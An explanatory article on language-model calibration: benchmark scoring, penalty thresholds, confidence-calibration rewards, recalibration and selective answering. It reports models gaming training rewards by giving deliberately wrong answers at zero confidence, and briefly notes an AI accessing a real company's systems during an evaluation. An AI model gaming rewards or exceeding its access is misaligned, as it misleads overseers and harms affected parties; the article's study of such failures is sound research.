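Most benchmarks count correct answers and don't require a probability. "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a mistake. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is never worse than declining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason confident falsehoods survive later training, since developers choose data, methods and models by their results on such tests.

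"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6 and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so admitting ignorance may still score lower than making something up.

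Two OpenAI models show what accuracy leaves out. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When the models were told that only correct answers would count and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining to guess.

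### Grading against a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a better expected score than declining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is just the threshold written as odds.

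| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2; the 2026 version gives the correct value, 3. A threshold of 0% gives ordinary accuracy scoring. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer can use the same formula, replacing points with the actual harm from a mistake.

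Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit some users, but their ranking depends on a penalty that neither was told. A model given the penalty can guess when there is none and leave uncertain questions unanswered when it is large.

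In 2026 they tested whether such grading would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy for false answers. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models of 2025. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the remedy raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

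At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90%. These models declined more often as the penalty rose, unlike several that Wang and colleagues tested, but not often enough to avoid negative scores.

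A threshold of 99% would test near certainty more strictly, but it has the same weakness as the log score. One error cancels 99 correct answers. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time will average 0.99 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as one that always answers "I don't know". Thresholds this high therefore need an answer key with an error rate well below 1%.

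Some evaluations already penalise guessing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. The net score for AA-Omniscience appears to work the same way, and *Confidence Bench* uses the Brier score. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. That model would also have a perfect Brier score, so both measures need to be reported with accuracy.

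### Rules that give the extremes more weight

A single threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. At t = 90%, an answer given with 91% confidence counts the same as one given with 99.99%. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by asking the model to state its confidence and grading the answer at every threshold. At each threshold, the answer counts if the stated confidence is high enough. Otherwise, they treat the model as having declined to answer.

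Wu and colleagues rescale the points before averaging over thresholds, so that a right answer always earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1. If every threshold has equal weight, the average is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is a Brier score with its sign reversed, plus one point for being right. Weighting thresholds in proportion to 1/[t(1 − t)] and leaving out the most extreme ones gives a clipped log score instead.

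This explains why the two rules treat near certainty differently. Under the Brier score, the thresholds between 90% and 99% have ten times the total weight of those between 99% and 99.9%, because the range is ten times as wide. Under the log score, the two ranges have nearly equal weight because each covers roughly a tenfold rise in the odds. An evaluator who cares mainly about claims above 99% can put even more weight there, and the rule remains proper as long as every threshold has some weight.

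A scoring rule can put different weights on the two ends of the confidence scale. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a rule that gives an answer with stated confidence c a score of c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The rule averages the original penalties, t/(1 − t), evenly over all thresholds without rescaling them. If a model is right 99% of the time, overstating its confidence by 0.9 percentage points lowers its average score by 0.014, about five times as much as understating it by the same amount. Under the Brier score, either error increases the average penalty by 0.000081.

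This rule penalises mistakes lightly at the bottom of the scale. Someone who wrongly gives a claim almost no chance gets about 0 points instead of the 1 point that full confidence would have earned, whereas the log loss would have no limit. That may be acceptable for a model's answers, where the main danger is false certainty that they are right. For safety forecasts, it matters how the evaluator words the claim. An overseer who wrongly rules out an accident loses at most a point if the claim is "there will be an accident", but can lose any amount if it is "there will be no accident".

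## Training and correcting models to state high confidence accurately

Developers can make a model's stated confidence more accurate by adding a scoring rule to its training reward, or by adjusting its stated confidence afterwards without retraining it. Both approaches can greatly reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy on questions like those used for training, but they help much less with unfamiliar questions and with claims of 99% or more.

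### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

Damani and colleagues trained a model to reason about a question, answer it and then state a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score. The reward is therefore 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

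If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The log score looks like a better choice for near certainty, since it penalises false certainty far more heavily. But combined with a point for correctness, it gives an honest answer an expected reward of

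p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is p minus its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at p = 0.5. A model can always earn exactly 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. It gets no point for correctness, but it pays no penalty either. Below about p = 0.65 the honest answer earns less than that.

| Chance of being right | Honest answer, Brier penalty | Honest answer, log penalty | Deliberately wrong answer, either penalty |
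|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. When trained with the log penalty, the model soon answered "−1" with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. When trained with the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

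The main experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Damani and colleagues removed some of the relevant passages from the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: right | Unfamiliar sets: calibration error |
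|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, but the error still averaged 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions. After training on mathematics, the error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. The log penalty did slightly worse than the Brier penalty on HotpotQA but did not collapse, so training doesn't always lead a model to the exploit.

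Some of the improvement came from having the model write out its reasons for doubt before stating its confidence. Without that step, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A model can also look well calibrated on one unfamiliar dataset by luck. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence for almost every answer. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because about 90% of its answers there happened to be right. Across all the unfamiliar datasets, its answers at 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

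### When a wrong answer pays

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) proves which rewards are safe from this exploit. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The two must form a proper scoring rule, with f never falling and g never rising as c increases. A right answer at the lowest confidence must also earn at least as much as a wrong one.

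The second condition works because an honest model's expected reward changes with p, its chance of being right, at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this difference can't become negative if it is at least zero at zero confidence, so the model never gains by choosing an answer less likely to be right. RLCR just meets the condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks it, because a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 while a wrong one would still earn 0. Whenever p is below one half, the model would then earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

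The study tested these predictions by training small models. The table shows the share of questions Qwen 2.5 (3B) answered correctly after training with each reward.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with passages removed, easy | HotpotQA with passages removed, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 63% | 21% | 32% |
| With Brier penalty | 51% | 63% | 20% | 31% |
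| With double Brier penalty | 0% | 53% | 10% | 32% |
| With log penalty | 0% | 20% | 2% | 27% |
| With log penalty at 0.19 weight | 53% | 63% | 21% | 31% |

On the HotpotQA variant, the unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some of the model's replies were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. But the theory doesn't predict when a model will learn the exploit during training. Under the double Brier penalty, the model stopped attempting DeepMath problems altogether but lost no accuracy on the hard BigMath problems, although its chance of answering those correctly was also below 50%. Rewards with no point for correctness, only a Brier or log penalty, drove accuracy to almost zero on every question set.

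Reducing the weight of the log penalty avoids the problem if stated confidence is also kept within limits. The weight of 0.19 is 1 ÷ ln 202, where 202 to 1 is the odds at the upper limit, and it is safe for confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%. By the same formula, a developer who wanted the penalty to distinguish claims up to 99.99% would need a weight of about 0.11, which makes the penalty weaker overall, but not drastically so.

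The study also designed some safe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models' errors generally shifted in the intended direction, and models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. One safe reward with an unlimited penalty for false certainty still reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. The proof is about the behaviour that earns the most reward, which training may not produce.

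### Training only the confidence figure

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to stop a model from gaining extra reward by giving deliberately wrong answers. The model answers first, and the training then treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence that follows. Because the reward never influences the choice of answer, the method can use a log score without adding a point for correctness.

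This training reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Leng and colleagues' two reward-model corrections left the error at 0.33 and 0.36 on the same questions. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to CommonsenseQA, where it was 0.28 before training and 0.29 afterwards.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9% when they calculate the reward. Like any cap on a log score, this means that training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing 99.9% from 99.99% or 100%. They consider the effect minor when the cut-off is this close to 100%, and for most uses it is, but those distinctions matter for rare failures.

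Their scale is a bigger limitation. The model states a whole number from 0 to 10, so it cannot express a confidence between 90% and 100%. With clipping, a model that writes "10" instead of "9" gains 0.104 if the answer is right and loses 4.6 if it is wrong. It gains on average when the odds of being right exceed 4.6 ÷ 0.104, or about 44 to 1, which is a probability of about 97.8%. A perfectly trained model would thus write "10" for any answer above that threshold, and a reader could not tell an answer with a one in 50 chance of being wrong from one with a one in a million chance.

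*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale, from 0 to 100. It takes the probability the model gives to each of the 101 figures and minimises the average Brier score, weighted by those probabilities, rather than sampling one figure and rewarding it. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that this average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure nearest to the true chance that its answer is correct. Even a model that does this perfectly would write "100" for any chance above 99.5%.

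Training on HotpotQA reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia. The same method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA error only from 0.63 to 0.42, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Averaging over risk thresholds

Users differ in how much risk they can accept, and Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model directly to adjust to this. They put a random confidence threshold in each prompt, told the model to answer only if its confidence was above the threshold, and set the penalty for mistakes to match. The training failed, and the model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold. It declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers when the threshold was certainty.

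Their behaviourally calibrated training instead has the model state one confidence figure and averages the reward over all thresholds, using the rule from the previous section. If all thresholds are weighted equally, an answer stated with 80% confidence earns 0.96 if right and loses 0.64 if wrong, the same as under RLCR.

In their July 2026 study, Wu and colleagues proved that any such average is safe from the wrong-answer exploit. They also tested the version that gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, which amounts to a clipped log score.

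They trained a model with four billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. With an ordinary reward for correctness, it solved 36% of them and had a calibration error of 0.56. With the even weighting, it solved 40% and the error fell to 0.18. With the weighting towards the extremes, it solved 36% and the error was 0.17. GPT-5 was much more accurate, at 68%, but hardly better calibrated, at 0.16. The model trained with the even weighting had higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

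On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, the model with even weighting was right only 6% of the time. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. Its confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 46 percentage points, so what it learned about doubt in mathematics carried over only in part.

Wu and colleagues also took confidence estimates from the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training and normally isn't used to produce the model's answers. The critic's error was 0.06 on BeyondAIME, the lowest of all, but 0.67 on SimpleQA.

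A model may be nearly certain of every step in a long solution and still be wrong overall. If ten steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole solution has about a 90% chance. Wu and colleagues trained one model so that the product of its step confidences matched the chance of a right final answer. Errors tend to occur together, so this left the individual steps overconfident. A wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in each step has a product of only 11%, which is suitably low for the solution as a whole. Using the lowest step confidence instead of the product made the step confidences more accurate, because the model then had to give low confidence to at least one step in a wrong solution.

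### Can these models pick out answers that are almost never wrong?

A model with a calibration error of 0.03 can still be seriously overconfident in the answers it gives with the highest confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) uses a measure closer to what a cautious user needs. It sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and counts how many the model could give, starting with the most confident, before the error rate exceeds a chosen limit. The figures below give that count as a share of all questions, and the mathematics columns average three question sets.

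| Method, on Qwen2.5-7B | Maths: no errors | Maths: 1% errors | Maths: 5% errors | HotpotQA: no errors | HotpotQA: 1% errors | HotpotQA: 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 34.7% |
| Threshold average weighted to the extremes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Separate classifier | 4.6% | 5.9% | 33.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 14.2% |
| CARE, Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method | 5.4% | 18.2% | 42.4% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 74.7% |

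After RLCR training, the model solved 73% of the mathematics problems, but no cut-off on its stated confidence would have selected a group of answers with a 1% error rate. One reason is that it used few distinct confidence values, mostly round ones such as 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose a model gives its highest confidence, 95%, to 400 answers, and 24 of them (6%) are wrong. Its confidence is only one percentage point too high, but a user who can accept at most 5% errors can't use any of the 400, because they all have the same stated confidence and the user can't pick out the safer ones.

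CARE addresses this by comparing answers with one another. It pools 384 recent answers and finds the confidence cut-off that would keep errors within each of several limits. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the cut-offs and wrong answers with confidence below them. It also rewards the model for spreading its confidence across the scale. Without this last reward, the share of mathematics problems the model could answer while keeping errors to 5% fell from 42.4% to 20.1%, and at a 1% limit it fell to zero.

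CARE's confidence figures are better read as a ranking than as probabilities. Its main reward has the same defect as the linear score: with the cut-offs fixed, it always favours higher confidence in an answer that is more likely right than wrong. The rewards for variety and a Brier term work against this, but the comparison itself doesn't require answers marked 99% to be right 99% of the time.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach ran the rival methods themselves with default settings, so the developers of those methods might have got better results. The measure is also harsh, since a few wrong answers at the highest confidence can reduce the result to zero. CARE did worse on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model, where it could answer only 0.7% of the mathematics problems at a 5% error rate. Even in the best case, it could answer only 18.2% of the mathematics problems at a 1% error rate, although the model got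 73% right.

Training on outcomes can also help agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In three simulated environments, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that the 10% of cases with the highest confidence succeeded 1.1 to 1.6 times as often as average before training, and about 4.3 times as often afterwards. That is a much better ranking, but still far from near certainty if, for example, only one task in ten succeeds overall, because the highest-confidence cases would then succeed about 43% of the time.

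### Confidence that follows consistency

The weaker results on unfamiliar questions may reflect what models learn from this kind of training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. The researchers read the prediction from the model's internal activity through a simple added layer instead of asking for it in words.

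They compared the predictions with accuracy and with consistency, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option, even if that option is wrong. The two usually agree in a competent model. But if a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics absent from its training questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. Across all ten models, the further a question was from the training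 data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

This gap is especially serious for claims of near certainty. A model that firmly holds a false belief will give consistent answers, so training may teach it to report high confidence in that belief. Asking the question again would not reveal the problem, since the model would probably give the same answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, but they tested only models that answered without reasoning. A model that works through a problem might find a contradiction.

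### Correcting the figures afterwards

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use answers whose correctness is known to learn how to convert its stated confidence into more accurate figures.

Temperature scaling uses a single number, T, usually chosen to minimise the log loss on the known answers. Developers normally apply it to the scores behind a model's token probabilities, but it works on stated confidence in the same way:

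corrected odds = stated odds^(1/T).

If T is 1, nothing changes. An overconfident model needs a T above 1, which pulls every figure towards 50%. With T = 2:

| Stated confidence | Stated odds | Corrected odds | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Fitting the single number T takes little data, but the same T applies to the whole confidence scale. If most of the answers known to be right or wrong have confidence between 60% and 95%, they largely determine T, and the correction at 99.9% is an extrapolation. If answers at 99.9% were wrong 10% of the time, the corrected figure of 97% would still understate their error rate by a factor of about three. A claim of exactly 100% stays at 100% for any T unless the developer first lowers it.

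Isotonic regression assumes only that corrected confidence should never fall as stated confidence rises. It starts from the share of answers that are correct at each stated confidence level and merges adjacent levels when the higher one has a lower share correct. Suppose a model is right on 170 of 200 answers stated at 90% confidence (85%) and on 82 of 100 stated at 95% (82%). The method merges the two levels and corrects both to their combined share, 84%.

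Suppose the same model gives 40 answers at 99% confidence and all are right. Isotonic regression would convert 99% into 100%, even though the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to the data would give a more sensible 98%, but 40 answers are too few to support 99.9% under any adjustment.

Some models have the opposite problem and state 99% confidence for almost every answer. Either method then has plenty of high-confidence answers to learn from, and can find that answers given at 99% are right, say, 72% of the time. The corrected figure would be accurate on average, but it would be the same for nearly every answer, so a user still couldn't tell which ones to trust.

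Conformal prediction, which Epstein and colleagues used to widen the intervals in FermiEval, gives a range or set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability. It sets the margin using the sizes of the model's errors on cases with known answers. For coverage of 1 − α with n such cases, the standard rule sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

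With 500 cases and 99% coverage, the margin is set by the miss at position 496 alone, which is the fifth-largest. If other developers repeated the exercise with their own 500 cases, about nine in ten would have a true miss rate between 0.4% and 1.8%. For 99.9% coverage, the rule requires position 501 of 500, which doesn't exist, so the only range it can guarantee is one that includes every possible value. A usable margin requires at least 99 cases for 99% coverage, 999 for 99.9% and 9,999 for 99.99%.

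Unlike the other two methods, this one offers a guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the model works. But the guarantee holds only on average. If a tenth of the questions were hard, a model could meet a 99% target by covering the answer on every easy question and missing it on one hard question in ten.

All three methods also assume that future questions resemble the known ones. Trained add-ons make the same assumption, and two studies measured how much their calibration worsens when it fails. The best separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to judge HotpotQA answers had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small network on their model's internal activity, and its error on trivia was 0.02, slightly better than their own method's. On CommonsenseQA its error was 0.48, compared with 0.28 for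 the untrained model's own stated confidence.

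## Acting on a model's stated confidence

Suppose that acting on an answer gains B if the answer is right and loses H if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. As with the benchmark penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, acting pays on average when the odds of being right, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed the loss divided by the gain, H/B. This means that

p > H ÷ (H + B).

The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should reject a case.

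Suppose a right answer saves an engineer one hour and a wrong one causes 100 hours of repairs. Then B = 1, H = 100 and the threshold for acting is 100/101, or 99.01%. If the model states 99.5% confidence and that figure is accurate, acting gains an average of 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 hours per case. If answers given at 99.5% are right only 85% of the time, acting loses an average of 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1 = 14.15 hours per case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about that accurate on trivia questions where its confidence averaged 99.4%. Even if the true accuracy were 99%, only half a point below the stated confidence, acting would lose slightly on average.

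### Higher stakes depend on less-tested claims

As the possible harm grows, the confidence threshold for acting rises closer to certainty, where checking a model's stated confidence takes the most answers. The last column of the table below uses the rule of three.

| Harm relative to gain (H/B) | Threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | Answers without an error needed to confirm it (approx.) |
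|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 | 30 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 1 in 101 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 1 in 1,001 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 | 30,000 |

In every row, a model that is wrong ten times as often as the acceptable rate loses 9B per case on average. If the harm is ten times the gain, such a model is wrong 91% of the time, which anyone would notice. But if the harm is 10,000 times the gain, its error rate is 0.1% instead of the acceptable 0.01%. That gap of 0.09 percentage points would barely affect expected calibration error, yet the average loss is still 9B.

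Doing nothing can also have a downside. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deducts C points when a model refuses a question it could have answered, since the user then has to get help elsewhere. This lowers the threshold to (H − C) ÷ (H + B). With C = 2, the engineer's threshold would fall from 99.01% to 97.03%.

### Who applies the threshold

A developer can tell the model the stakes and let it decide whether to answer, or have separate software compare the model's stated confidence with a threshold. The first option is unreliable. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models and found that adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at a 75% threshold. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. Someone who tested only one threshold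 could have concluded that the models were following it.

Larger models respond more to these instructions. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the decisions of Google's Gemma 27B depended on both its confidence and the instructed threshold, but too little on its confidence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

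Applying the threshold from outside reduces the losses, but it can't correct the models' stated confidence. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, using penalties of 10 points or more per error and a scale on which refusing every question scores 0. When the models decided for themselves whether to answer, they scored between −0.52 and −0.86. When the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, every model improved, but all ten still scored below zero. Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Its stated confidence averaged 89% on these very hard questions, which let many wrong answers pass the threshold.

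Recalibrating a model's stated confidence may not be enough if the questions change. Moon recalibrated the small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to another. This worked worse than just adding the "I abstain" line to the prompt.

A model that answers more questions correctly can still be a worse one to act on. Lei and colleagues gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal because they lacked needed information or had some other flaw. Language models acting as judges estimated how harmful each mistake would be. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, but refused only 62% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and refused 92% of the flawed ones. It had the highest overall score, 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.6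 Sol. When the researchers turned on reasoning for MiMo V2.5, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but its overall score fell because it refused far fewer of the flawed questions.

In these tests, a model makes one decision per question, whereas an agent makes many in a row, often with nobody checking its conclusions before it acts on them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which Claude Mythos 5 gained access to a real company's systems after it had "convinced itself it was still in a simulation". Anthropic later wrote that it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

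### Selective answering

Selective answering accepts a model's answer if the model's confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise sends the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the cut-off reduces coverage and should also reduce selective risk. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes selective answering from a model's own "I don't know", which the model learns in training. A user can set the cut-off after training and change it at any time.

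Selective answering depends on how well a model ranks its answers, which is different from how well calibrated it is. Imagine two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 500 | 499 |
| A | 40% | 500 | 301 |
| B | 80% | 1,000 | 800 |

Model B's confidence doesn't help an engineer choose which answers to use, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Model A is badly calibrated, but an engineer who knew its record could act on every answer it gives at 60% and ignore the rest. With B = 1 and H = 100, acting on those 500 answers would gain 499 − 100 = 399 hours. The record is only just long enough to justify this, because after one error in 500 answers the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.95%, and the highest acceptable rate is 0.99%.

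Some decisions require only a ranking of cases by the model's confidence. If a hospital has time to review 50 cases a day, it can send the 50 with the lowest confidence to a doctor, whatever the exact confidence figures are. Meeting a fixed accuracy target also requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses such a set to choose the lowest confidence cut-off at which the marked answers reach the target. Accuracy will tend to be a little higher on the marked answers than on new ones, because a cut-off can meet the target partly by chance.

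A model's stated probabilities need to be correct when the stakes differ from case to case. A pharmacist who asks a model about many drugs might need 90% confidence for one and 99.9% for another, and a single tested cut-off can't work for both. The pharmacist needs the stated figure to be right at each level, including the highest, where there is usually the least data.

Ranking a model's answers by a better measure of confidence can let it answer far more questions at the same error rate, without changing any of the answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two ways of ranking a small Qwen model's answers to science questions. Ranking by average token probability let the model answer only 0.9% of the questions at a 10% error rate. Ranking by the results of a second prompt, in which the model checked its own answers, let it answer 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, the self-check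 helped much less, and a simpler measure based on token probability did better than the self-check.

### When there are too few right answers to select

Even a perfect ranking can't select right answers that the model never gave. Suppose a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them. The answered cases can't include more right answers than there are in total, so the accuracy on them is at most

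p ÷ c, or 100% if that is lower.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this limit to check whether models could safely flag diagnoses of rare diseases. Each case listed a real patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the model returned five possible diseases with a confidence for each. The table shows how often some of the systems put the correct disease first when it was ultra-rare (affecting fewer than about one person in 100,000).

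| System | Correct disease first | Highest possible accuracy when answering 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.6% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, trained for medicine | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 22.4% | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the eight small general models on these diseases. It would be right in about 46 of 1,000 cases, so if it answered only 100 of them, at least 54 answers would be wrong, however good its confidence figures were. To reach 99% accuracy, it could answer at most 4.6% of the cases. Recalibration can't raise this limit, so the remedy is a more accurate model, a lower target, fewer answers or a longer list of suggestions for each patient.

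The limit can only rule models out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could in principle be right every time on a tenth of the cases, but its confidence would have to rank its answers almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues also found that models could rank well and still be badly overconfident. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones about 90% of the time. Yet on the 16% of ultra-rare cases where it was most confident, only 16% of its answers were right. A good ranking helps much less when wrong answers outnumber right ones by more than 20 to 1.

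An older program that compares the patient's findings with published disease profiles did better, putting the correct disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases. Jiang and colleagues then selected the 10% of cases in which it was most confident. When they measured confidence by the top disease's score, 46% of these diagnoses were right. When they used the gap between the top two scores, 81% were right. The program's diagnoses were the same both times, but the two measures selected different cases.

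Those accuracy figures may be too high, because many of the patient records and disease profiles came from the same publications and the same curator. With the strictest correction for this overlap, the program was right in 5.2% of all cases and 12.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on a tenth of cases would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, but their whole collection contains 4,780. No hospital could certify 99% accuracy.

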